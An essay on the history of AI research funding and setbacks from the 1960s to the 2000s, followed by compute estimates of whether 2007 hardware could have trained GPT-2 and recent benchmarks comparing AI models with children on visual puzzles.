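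Pierce was right to worry about how people would read the report. Hutchins (1996) notes that most of the funded research on language processing had been on full-scale translation, so a loss of faith in translation threatened nearly the whole subject. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. But the decline had started before the report. The Air Force, the largest funder, spent about $1.5 million a year in 1959 and 1960, and less than $1 million in four of the next five years. ALPAC probably hastened the decline, and its assessment of the programs was correct.

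### A verdict on robots in a child's world

In Britain, criticism fell on the kind of research most likely to lead to a childlike machine. Grant applications for AI were increasing, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted the computer that most American laboratories used. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent 39 days on it and charged £491.40, according to Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*

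Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, divided AI into three kinds of work:

- **Advanced automation** aims at practical jobs, such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **Computer-based brain research** tests theories in psychology and neurobiology.
- **Building robots** is supposed to connect the other two. It includes programs without bodies that use language or solve common-sense problems in a small artificial world.

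Lighthill found respectable achievements in automation and brain research, though fewer than people had hoped. He thought the case for building robots was much weaker. He noted that builders usually designed robots for a child's world, where they played games, did puzzles, built towers of bricks and recognised pictures in drawing books. He saw no sign that robots would progress beyond this stage, though their builders could reply that the work was still at an early stage.

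Lighthill's best argument was that programs worked only when their builders had put in a great deal of knowledge about one subject. This was a fair description of the programs of 1972, and a funder who wanted results soon could reasonably conclude that specialised work was the better investment. But one would expect the same evidence if general intelligence were possible but very hard. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field, and that his three categories left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving independently of both practical uses and brains.

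Agar found that the council had given Lighthill some initial direction, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The council was also concerned about cost, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). At Edinburgh, departments with heavy teaching loads resented a group that mostly did research and received a lot of publicity. The report was therefore less independent than it appeared, although several of its criticisms were sound.

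British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next major effort was part of the Alvey programme, a £350 million computing initiative that began in 1983. But Lighthill said in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by changing how the university organised it.

### The end of free money in America

American researchers had been much better off. From 1962 the defence agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA, put large sums into computing and let the leading AI laboratories choose their own problems. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, calls the decade a "Belle Epoque". ARPA's support was close to the patient funding that Minsky later missed, and his laboratory at MIT was one of the main beneficiaries.

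The Pentagon's open-ended funding of AI research ended partly for reasons that had little to do with AI. The Vietnam War made Congress suspicious of defence research, and the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Pentagon from paying for work without a direct military purpose. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, pressed AI researchers for applications. A five-year, $15 million programme on speech understanding ended in 1976. One of its programs, Harpy, had met the target of recognising connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but DARPA did not fund a follow-up programme.

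Incentives changed in these years, and a researcher who wanted to spend ten years on common sense now had to explain how the work would benefit the military. But the laboratories had already had generous funding and freedom for most of a decade, and had produced programs such as SHRDLU that worked only in the small worlds they were built for.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what people took from it

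Connectionists instead blamed their loss of support on Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Its theorems about single-layer networks like Rosenblatt's covered much more than XOR. For example, such a network cannot determine whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd unless at least one of its association units takes input from every point. It also cannot determine whether a drawing is in one piece unless some units take input from more and more points as the picture gets larger. A network whose units each take input from only a small area therefore cannot do either task on large pictures.

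Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about training networks with more layers. They wrote that in their intuitive judgement this extension would be "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) examines how a judgement became an accepted fact. It uses a general account of scientific controversies, in which researchers can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone does not end a dispute. The dispute ends when one side has gathered so many allies and resources that the other can no longer compete. Newcomers then learn the winners' interpretation as established fact, and arguing for the alternative becomes harder every year. In Olazaran's account, the dispute over neural networks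 closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s.

In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributed the "official" reading of the book to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own leaders and system for allocating money. The timing supports him, because ARPA had begun funding symbolic AI seven years before the book appeared. Marvin Denicoff, whose US Navy office supported Rosenblatt, said ARPA's backing of symbolic AI was far larger, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 17*, an online history.

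In *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the story as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. The artificial sister wants the defence agency's money for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival. Papert thought this version far too simple but admitted there had been some hostility behind the research.

Olazaran follows sociologists who hold that the end of a controversy is what makes one side technically superior, so that superiority cannot explain why the controversy ended. That goes too far here, because nobody in 1969 had a good way to train hidden layers, and the critics would have had a much harder time if somebody had. Olazaran's account is better at explaining why so few people looked for a method afterwards, and why Werbos's 1974 thesis attracted so little attention.

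The neglect of neural networks may have delayed progress on them by about a decade. Moravec estimated that a typical AI program had roughly the same computing power in 1975 as in 1985, so somebody could probably have trained a network like NETtalk ten years sooner. The neglect is much less likely to have prevented a childlike intelligence by 2007, because researchers had more than twenty years after backpropagation became widely known, and their networks did not come close to one.

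### Two expensive attempts

Funding returned in the 1980s. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent about $400 million on it over ten years. Its engineers set out to build computers with many processors that reasoned by logic, and hoped people would eventually be able to talk to them. They built working machines, but few people wanted them, and the project did not produce anything like general intelligence.

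The Japanese project helped DARPA persuade Congress to pay for an American one. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on Strategic Computing, a programme to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), the planners wanted machines that would run ten billion instructions a second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the products that DARPA promised the armed services: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy.

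| Part of the programme | Result, according to Roland and Shiman |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition and language | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Computer vision | No method that could reliably turn image data into a coherent picture of a scene |
| Expert systems | Useful planning programs, but no general-purpose system |
| Battle management | Two planning and analysis systems for the Navy |
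| Pilot's associate | Some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cancelled, though research continued on Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicles |

The general-purpose expert system was the part of DARPA's programme closest to general intelligence. Researchers already had programs that could chain rules together, reason with uncertain evidence or let specialised modules share partial results. DARPA wanted one system that combined all of these and would work on any subject once somebody had entered the knowledge. Nobody managed to build it, but some of the narrower programs were very successful. People credited one, which planned the loading of military transport, with doing enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI.

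A defender of the incentive explanation could say that this money also came with pressure for quick results. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to follow the research wherever it led, while his superior, Robert Cooper, needed vehicles and other products to show Congress. Budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, withdrew support from expert systems because he saw little progress.

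Better management would probably not have been enough. Vision and expert systems had seemed the two most promising technologies but became the greatest disappointments, while speech recognition did well under the same managers. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme "went where the technology allowed it to go". *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's review of their book, similarly suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

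The programme was a much poorer test of other methods. Most of its AI work used hand-written knowledge, and interest in neural networks rose and fell again before it ended. Even its target for computer speed was only a ten-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The programme spent a billion dollars without making expert systems general, but we cannot infer from this what the same money would have achieved with large trained networks, which no computer of the time could have run at a useful size.

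Private investors had a similar experience. In the mid-1980s start-ups sold expert-system software and Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, AI researchers' favourite programming language. A common estimate puts the Lisp machine industry at half a billion dollars. It collapsed from 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs more cheaply, so the collapse is weak evidence about the programs themselves.

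The problems with AI software are better evidence. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two expert-system companies that DARPA had supported, retreated to their earlier niches. In *Memories of being an NL researcher in 1990*, Reiter (2026) recalls products that let people question a database in English. Customers bought them mostly out of curiosity. Experts preferred to write database commands, and beginners got frustrated because they asked questions the database could not answer. By the early 1990s the field was in its second AI winter.

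### Keeping score

Funders then wanted proof of progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of the change, traces it to the late 1980s, when US government agencies began to organise research around benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task with a shared set of examples and a score that everybody computes in the same way. In speech recognition the usual score is the word error rate:

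(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If somebody says "put the cup on the table" and the program writes "put a cup on table", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of six, an error rate of 33%.

With a score like this, a research group can try a change and know the same week whether it helped. Other groups can copy a successful method without accepting the theory behind it, and a programme manager can see on a graph what the funding has achieved. Benchmarks also made it harder to pass off a demonstration on a few chosen examples as a general ability, a practice Schank had complained about in the programs of the 1970s.

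Nobody had a benchmark for the general intelligence of a three-year-old. A program that could see, talk and learn at a basic level would have lost every contest to a specialised rival, and a doctoral student who spent five years on it might have had nothing to publish. It was safer for a student's career to lower the error rate on handwritten digit recognition by a tenth of a percentage point.

Judging research by measured performance also favours ideas that work quickly. Reiter recalls that the leading journal on computational linguistics published only 14 papers in 1990, and that one of them proposed using statistics to translate. The method performed worse than hand-written rules and did not overtake them in practice until the early 2000s. The editors published the paper because they were interested in unusual ideas. They might have rejected it if they had judged papers mainly by measured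 performance, although statistical methods later benefited more than any others from that kind of evaluation.

### The revival under a new name

A few researchers still wanted to build a mind. In the early 2000s some of them began calling their goal "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to distinguish it from what most of the field was doing. Ben Goertzel, who ran a small company called Novamente, organised a workshop on AGI near Washington in 2006. A book of papers he edited with Cassio Pennachin came out in 2007, and the first regular conference followed in 2008.

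When Goertzel visited Google to give a talk in May 2007, he wondered whether the company had a secret AGI project. Peter Norvig, its director of research, introduced him by joking that he had to modify the company's planning software to enter "Human-level intelligence" for 2030 after one of the founders asked about strong AI. Within an hour, he said, somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel concluded that Google was not seriously trying to build one, although the cost would have been trivial for it. Novamente, which had far less money and far fewer computers, planned to start its system in virtual worlds such as *Second Life* and let it read Wikipedia later.

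This seems to support Minsky, since one of the richest technology companies in the world worked on narrow products while the people who wanted general intelligence had almost no resources. But Goertzel thought AGI was a deep conceptual problem that good programming and large amounts of data would not solve. A friend of his predicted that Google would produce only a "cute toolbox" of clever algorithms with a huge supply of raw data.

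In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer while working on translation, a narrow task with a standard metric. The transformer became the basis of general language models trained on enormous amounts of text. If Google had given Goertzel's group a large budget in 2007, the group would probably have spent it on a different kind of system.

### Would more patience have helped?

Incentives explain a good deal about what researchers worked on. They help explain why so few studied neural networks in the 1970s, why expert systems attracted so much money in the 1980s, and why Minsky found so few people working on common sense in the 2000s.

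Funding and incentives explain much less well why the general projects that did find support fell short. ARPA gave the AI laboratories most of a decade of freedom in the 1960s. The Fifth Generation project ran for ten years, and Cyc for more than thirty. Their sponsors were in different countries and had different reasons for paying, so one funder's impatience cannot explain why they all fell short. But nearly all of these projects relied mainly on knowledge and rules that people wrote by hand. A patient funder who had backed neural networks instead might have got further, but would still have had to wait for much faster computers.

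The turn to narrow tasks may even have sped up progress toward general intelligence. It produced large collections of labelled examples and got researchers used to adopting whichever method scored best. When large neural networks began to get the best scores after 2007, researchers who had dismissed them for years quickly switched to them.

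## Later tests of whether 2007 hardware would have sufficed

The researchers who turned to large neural networks after 2007 got faster machines, more data and new ideas at about the same time, so their success does not show which of these had been missing. One can separate these factors by working out what researchers in 2007 could have built with their own computers and text if they had known today's methods.

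### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights. It had learned to predict the next word in about 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue a passage on almost any subject for several fluent paragraphs, though it often contradicted itself. The blogger dynomight worked out how long BlueGene/L would have taken to train it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much arithmetic GPT-2 took, so dynomight compared four estimates and settled on a round 10²¹ FLOP. From late 2005 BlueGene/L could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which gives

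10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

No computer trains a network at full speed, because its processors spend much of their time waiting for data. MIT FutureTech's 2026 article *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* assumes 25% of full speed for a 2012 supercomputer and 40% for current chips. At 25%, the 41 days become 165. The other estimates of the computation needed to train GPT-2 give times from one to 14 months.

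| Estimate of GPT-2's training cost | Full speed, 2005 machine | 25% of full speed, 2005 machine | 25% of full speed, after the 2007 upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (a standard formula, assuming one pass through the text) | 8 days | 31 days | 18 days |
| 8 × 10²⁰ (unsourced reports of two days on 256 chips) | 33 days | 132 days | 77 days |
| 10²¹ (dynomight's round figure) | 41 days | 165 days | 97 days |
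| 2.5 × 10²¹ (a published estimate) | 103 days | 413 days | 242 days |

Even 25% of full speed may be optimistic, because BlueGene/L divided its work among more than 100,000 small processors, and Moravec's trouble with the Connection Machine shows how much slow exchanges between processors can hold back a program. At 5%, the round figure's worth of computation would take more than two years on the 2005 machine. Memory would have been less of a problem. Training usually needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 24 gigabytes for GPT-2, far less than IBM's rat-scale simulation had used on part of the same computer.

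According to dynomight, BlueGene/L cost $290 million. If it had a working life of seven years, 165 days of use would have cost about $19 million, plus electricity and failed attempts. Cyc's owners eventually spent more than ten times that. Someone who knew exactly what to build and had access to the nuclear weapons programme's machine could probably have trained GPT-2 in 2007.

GPT-2 was not a childlike intelligence. It handled only text, and it learned nothing lasting from the people who used it.

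### Larger programs, and running one slowly

A standard approximation puts training at six operations for every weight and every word. (Language models actually work with pieces of words, but the difference hardly matters here.) GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion words, so it took

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The upgraded BlueGene/L would have needed 21 years for this at full speed, and more than 80 at a quarter of it.

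Using the finished network takes far less computation than training it. Producing a word takes about two operations per weight, or 350 billion for GPT-3, which a good desktop of 2007 could have done in seven seconds. But the weights fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, too much for the desktop's memory, so it would have had to read them from hard disks again for every word. At 80 megabytes a second, that would have taken a little over an hour per word, or about a day for a 20-word answer.

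Someone in 2007 could therefore have held a very slow conversation with GPT-3 if they had been given the weights. The obstacle was the learning, as with a simulated childhood, because no computer of the time could have produced those weights within a reasonable number of years.

For the most capable recent models the gap is much wider. MIT FutureTech's article takes 10²⁶ FLOP as the cost of training a model like Claude Opus and prices that amount of arithmetic on the hardware of three periods, in today's dollars:

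- **1946:** on ENIAC, which did about 500 operations a second, $9 billion trillion, or 70 million times the world's current annual output.
- **2012:** on copies of Titan, then the fastest supercomputer, $12 billion.
- **2026:** on rented chips, $105 million.

BlueGene/L would have needed about 6,600 years at full speed. The figures cover only the cost of machines and electricity, not of finding the methods or collecting the text.

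Epoch AI, a research group, asked a similar question about the graphics cards of 2012. That year, Hinton and two students used two video-game cards to train AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs. Epoch AI simulated the largest training run that the same model of card could have managed in three months without losing too much time to communication between cards. The result was 10²⁶ FLOP on 16 million cards, which would have cost about $5 billion. Some of the network delays in the simulation were guesses, and nobody has connected 16 million of these cards.

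By the same figures, about 300 of these cards running at 25% of full speed could have done the 10²¹ FLOP needed to train GPT-2 in 97 days. The cards would have cost roughly $90,000. A university department could have paid that in 2012, seven years before GPT-2 appeared, so the price of computing cannot be the whole reason for the delay.

### Which new methods would have helped

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If this gain held at every scale, a desktop using modern methods would have matched a machine 22,000 times as fast using the older methods, which would suggest that AI research in 2007 mainly lacked ideas.

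Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out what accounted for the factor of 22,000. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to predict text as well as before.

| Modern component | Computation it saves |
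|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| A rule that adapts the size of each weight's changes (AdamW) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way to mark the positions of words | 1.44 times |
| A newer curve for the units | 1.17 times |
| A different timetable for shrinking the weight changes | Less than 1.05 times |

These savings do not multiply. Going from an LSTM to the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the savings from the separate steps had predicted a factor of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't fit the old engine, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributes. Even with generous estimates from other work for better data, better ways of splitting words,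 and networks that use only some of their weights at a time, they reached a total factor of about 76.

They then looked at scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million, on the same kind of web text. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results at each budget:

loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ

Here *C* is the training computation in FLOP, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next word. The 1.9 is the uncertainty that no predictor could remove. *A* is 39.7 and α is 0.067 for the LSTM, compared with 86.2 and 0.093 for the transformer. The transformer's larger α means its loss falls faster as *C* grows.

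A network with loss *L* is, on average, as unsure of the next word as somebody choosing among e^*L* equally likely ones. One can put two budgets from 2007 into the curves, nine days on a good desktop at a quarter of its full speed and dynomight's figure for BlueGene/L:

| Budget | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP (desktop) | A choice among 193 | A choice among 110 |
| 10²¹ FLOP (BlueGene/L) | A choice among 32 | A choice among 17 |

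An LSTM would need about 15 times as much computation to match the transformer on the desktop. A laboratory in 2007 with the transformer and one ordinary computer would therefore have done no better than one with 15 such computers and the LSTM, a method from 1997. To match the transformer on BlueGene/L, the LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much computation, which no machine of the time could have supplied.

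So better methods alone would have gained little on most researchers' budgets. The old method on the big machine also far outperforms the new method on the desktop.

The BlueGene/L row needs caution because it extends the curves about 5,000-fold beyond the data, in which the largest networks took around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves further, to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP typical of notable models in 2023, where they estimate a 3,360-fold total reduction in the compute needed. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer and a further factor of 3.7 to a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of text. But when they changed the difference between the two values of α by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to tune large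 transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve.

Other estimates of the transformer's advantage also vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates it at about 7 times, with a range of 3 to 46, from a statistical analysis of published models. The paper also cites a translation test in which an older network needed 61 times as much computation as the transformer. The size of the advantage at a large budget is therefore very uncertain. The finding that it is modest for small networks is much more certain, because Gundlach and colleagues measured it directly.

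### Old networks with new methods

Andrej Karpathy ran a more concrete test in 2022 by rebuilding the 1989 Bell Laboratories digit reader. The original took three days to train on a workstation, and his version took 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the old size. He then added modern methods one at a time, and separately tried more data.

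| Version | Misread digits out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods, 7,291 examples | 82 |
| With a modern error measure and AdamW | 72 |
| Also with slightly shifted copies of the images | 43 |
| Also with dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 examples | 54 |
| All the modern methods, 50,000 examples | 24 |

The new methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without making the network larger. With them, training on the 1989 workstation would have taken almost twelve days instead of three, which would still have been practical for LeCun's team. Karpathy chose the changes while watching the test score, which may make them look slightly better than they are, but the improvement is too large for that to explain much of it.

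Then he ran out of easy gains. A miniature transformer for images did worse than the old convolutional design. Many later inventions, such as connections that skip layers, matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually need a bigger computer to make further progress. By then, the time traveller's network would read digits very well but have no more general ability than before.

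Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes a hobbyist who trained a tiny transformer on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. Such a machine can train a transformer, but only on a toy task.

### Two trillion words

Training a large network may take huge amounts of text as well as hardware, and by 2007 at least one company, Google, had enough text. In August 2006, *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) announced that Google had processed just over a trillion words from public web pages. The next year, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) used up to two trillion. By comparison, GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 7 billion words, and GPT-3 on around 300 billion.

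Google used the text to improve its translations. A translation program generates several English sentences, and a language model helps select the one that sounds most natural. Google's language models estimated how likely a word was to follow "serve as the" by dividing the number of times all four words occurred together by the number of times the first three did. In Google's collection, "serve as the inspiration" occurs 1,390 times and "serve as the inspector" 66 times, so "inspiration" is about 21 times as likely to come next.

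Most long word sequences never occur, even in a trillion words of text. Brants and colleagues explain in a patent application that when the program cannot find a sequence, it drops the earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and applies a penalty. They named the simplest version of this method Stupid Backoff.

The method has two weaknesses that more text cannot fix. First, a model that counts sequences of up to five words uses only the last four to predict the next. If a sentence begins "The cup that her grandmother brought back from Japan fell and", the model has to choose between "broke" and "barked" without using the word "cup". Second, it treats every word as unrelated to every other, so a million sentences about cups don't improve its predictions about mugs. Bengio's next-word network of 2003 had already dealt with the second weakness by giving similar words similar lists of numbers.

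Researchers outside Google had less data to work with. The company published its counts on six DVDs, but only for sequences of up to five words that occurred at least 40 times. Nobody could have used these counts to train a network to follow a paragraph. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) describes a set of language models, each trained only on text written before the end of a given year. Its sources, news articles and old versions of Wikipedia, supplied enough text to train the smallest version of GPT-2 for each year from 2011. They presumably contained too little text for earlier years.

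But Wikipedia and the news are a small part of the web. In *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues removed spam and duplicates from a research collection of web pages from 2009 and had 126 billion words of English left. A determined group could probably have gathered a similar collection in 2007. GPT-2's builders chose pages that users of the website Reddit had recommended, but Reddit was only two years old in 2007, so the quality of the earlier collection would have been mixed. However, according to Gundlach and colleagues, most web collections used for training are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

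A shortage of data is a stronger explanation for vision than for language. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection for which Stanford researchers recruited some 49,000 people over the internet, according to MacKenzie's *AI's Scale* (2026). The 2007 PASCAL contest had far fewer pictures.

### Why nobody trained a large network on this text

Google had the text, thousands of computers and a use for better language models, and Bengio had already published his network. The main reason Google didn't combine them was probably cost.

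*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, 2003) reported that five training passes through 14 million words of news took more than three weeks on 40 processors, or about 840 processor-days. Google's team used 400 machines for two days, or 800 machine-days, to build a counting model from 31 billion words with a careful method for handling rare sequences. Counting therefore covered 2,000 times as much text in roughly the same machine time. The careful method required too much computation for the full two trillion words, so the team used a simpler method called Stupid Backoff.

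At the speed of Bengio's network, a single pass through two trillion words would have taken about 66,000 processor-years. That network had only 60 hidden units. By a rough estimate, training it took 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, 200,000 times less than training GPT-2.

The results did not suggest that a larger investment would be worthwhile. The best counting model's predictions of the next word were 24% more uncertain than the network's on about a million words of text, but only 8% more uncertain on the 14 million words of news. Anyone who extended this trend to a trillion words would have expected the network's advantage to vanish.

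That would have been a mistake, because the shrinking advantage was probably a result of too little computing power. The network trained on the larger collection showed no sign of memorising its examples, which suggests that it was too small or had trained too briefly to use all the text. The advantage grew again with a big enough network. In a comparison on a billion words, reported much later in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017), a recurrent network was as unsure of the next word as somebody choosing among 51 equally likely words, while the best counting model was as unsure as somebody choosing among 68.

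Slow training also made it hard to improve the networks. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) describes a language network with 100 hidden units that took about four weeks to train on Wikipedia, and another three weeks on a larger collection. The researchers wrote that they could not try many combinations of settings because each attempt took weeks. Instead, they trained several networks for a while, kept the best, and started the next ones from it. A group that can run only about a dozen experiments a year will find few new ideas, even if its people are very good.

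### Can hardware, data and ideas be separated?

On paper, modern methods on a typical researcher's computer in 2007 would have produced a slightly better toy language model. The old methods on BlueGene/L would have produced a much better language model than anybody had, but one clearly worse than GPT-2. Modern methods on BlueGene/L would have produced something like GPT-2, given a few months and some cleaned-up web pages. Ideas and hardware each made the other more useful, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the delay.

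Hardware and ideas are harder to separate in practice, because researchers needed fast computers to find the ideas. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose advantage grows with scale looks unremarkable in a small test. Someone who had thought of the transformer in 2000 and tried it on a workstation might well have seen a small improvement, found the model awkward to train, and moved on.

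Hinton's recollections support this. He and his colleagues were depressed that other methods worked a little better than their networks, and thought they had the wrong algorithms. In a 2019 interview that MacKenzie quotes, he said "it turned out it was mainly a question of scale". This conclusion is convenient for him because he had spent decades defending neural networks, but it also means much of his work on better algorithms mattered less than he had believed.

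*The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues more broadly that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware, not because it is better. Neural networks are its main example of an idea that hardware held back. Ordinary processors handled one long sequence of instructions well, but networks with many layers need many simple multiplications at once, and the processors could not fetch the numbers from memory fast enough. The chips that solved this problem were originally made for video games.

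MIT FutureTech's article goes further and attributes both algorithms and data largely to cheap computing. Claude Shannon was predicting text from counts in 1948, and backpropagation was also an old idea. With more powerful machines, researchers would have learned earlier which of these ideas were worth pursuing. The web's text also exists only because hundreds of millions of people could afford a computer to write it on. The article comes from the same research group as Gundlach and colleagues' paper, so the two are not independent.

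This argument is persuasive for the period before about 2005, when even 10²¹ FLOP was out of reach. It explains less about the years from 2012 to 2019, when the computation for GPT-2 had become cheap but the model did not yet exist. Researchers spent those years experimenting on cheap graphics cards, and in doing so they invented attention and the transformer and learned how to train large networks. Their use of this hardware supports FutureTech's argument, but the work took seven years, which suggests that better hardware does not lead to new ideas very quickly.

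To explore what else was missing, Dynomight imagines that civilisation collapses and that, a thousand years later, people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. They remember nothing about language models except that 10²¹ FLOP and a huge amount of text will produce a useful one. Dynomight thinks they would build one sooner than we did. The Moon landing was possible as a single large project because engineers in 1961 knew the physics and what success would look like, but nobody in 2005 knew what a large language model would cost, how to improve one, or whether it would be any good.

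The evidence available in 2007 probably helps explain why BlueGene/L, then the world's fastest computer, was not used to train a language model. A proposal to use it for five months to predict the next word would have had to rest on results from networks with 60 hidden units, whose lead over models based on word counts was shrinking. The physicists at Livermore would have had good reason to turn the proposal down.

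## Comparisons of later AI systems with children

GPT-2 would not have seemed like a small child, even if it had been trained in 2007. Its successors know far more and can also process images, so researchers have begun to give them the same tests as children. These models have had more computing power, text and money than anyone could have hoped for in 2007. If they still fail at something a six-year-old finds easy, a lack of resources is less likely to be the whole reason.

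### Three tests of models and children

For *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 picture puzzles that need very little language or knowledge. In one, winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the player has to match each item to its bin. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, jumped to the wrong line at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.

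Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the full set. Gemini 3 Pro got 49.7%, GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus got 14.2%. Gemini's results varied a lot between types of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 68% |
| Choose the right view of a solid object | 94% | 67% |
| Find the way through a maze | 95% | 30% |
| Count the blocks in a pile, including hidden ones | 100% | 21% |
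| Find the matching figure | 80% | 15% |

Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, had a 45-minute class period to finish a shorter version with 20 questions. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions, so its size is approximate.

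Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn a picture into words too early, and a winding line is hard to represent in words. They also tested image generators, which could answer by drawing on the picture. The best one solved 18% of 280 puzzles, and none of the generators solved a maze, so being able to answer without words was not enough.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar gap in the same month. Twenty models answered 500 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as jigsaws, hidden shapes and tangled lines. The best model, GPT-5, scored 67 out of 100, while three children aged six and seven averaged 95. Three children are far too few to establish what is normal at that age. Some of the tasks are also odd examples of what the paper calls "simple human instincts". Adults have to teach children to read a clock, for instance.

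The models' mistakes are more informative than the averages. When a picture showed a cat with five legs, models often answered that it had four. The simple symbolic program in the Tweety example made much the same mistake of putting a general fact ahead of a particular one when it concluded that a penguin could fly.

Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, had a much better sample of children. Their June paper uses answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. A computer chose questions to suit each child, so percentages of correct answers would not be comparable. The researchers instead estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the simplest version of their method, the chance of a correct answer is

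e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a child one point above it has a 73% chance. The researchers could use these ability and difficulty scores to estimate how the children would have done on questions they never saw, and compare them with models that had answered every question.

The models did fairly well at vocabulary, understanding sentences and mathematics. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the mathematics questions used in the researchers' question-by-question comparison. But every model scored close to chance on a mental rotation test, which required telling a rotated copy of a shape from its mirror image. Children found fractions relatively difficult, while the models had the most trouble counting things in a picture.

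The researchers shrank every image to 512 × 512 pixels and limited the length of the answers, which may have lowered the best models' scores slightly. But these limits seem unlikely to explain chance-level scores on a choice between two shapes.

### How fast the gaps closed

Chen and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve their puzzles. In the one family of models where they compared sizes, the largest scored only 22%. Yet scores rose quickly in the months after they published. The Chinese company Moonshot reports on Hugging Face that its model Kimi K3 scored 85.7% on BabyVision. ProPakistani reports that, in the same comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%. The gap between the best model and the adults had shrunk from 44 points to less than 4.

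These models could write and run Python programs while they worked. A program can enlarge part of a picture or follow a line point by point, so the scores don't show that the models see as well as adults do. The help is partly fair, since people also trace mazes with a finger or pencil. It is also unclear what age a score of 90.5% corresponds to, because nobody gave the full set to children.

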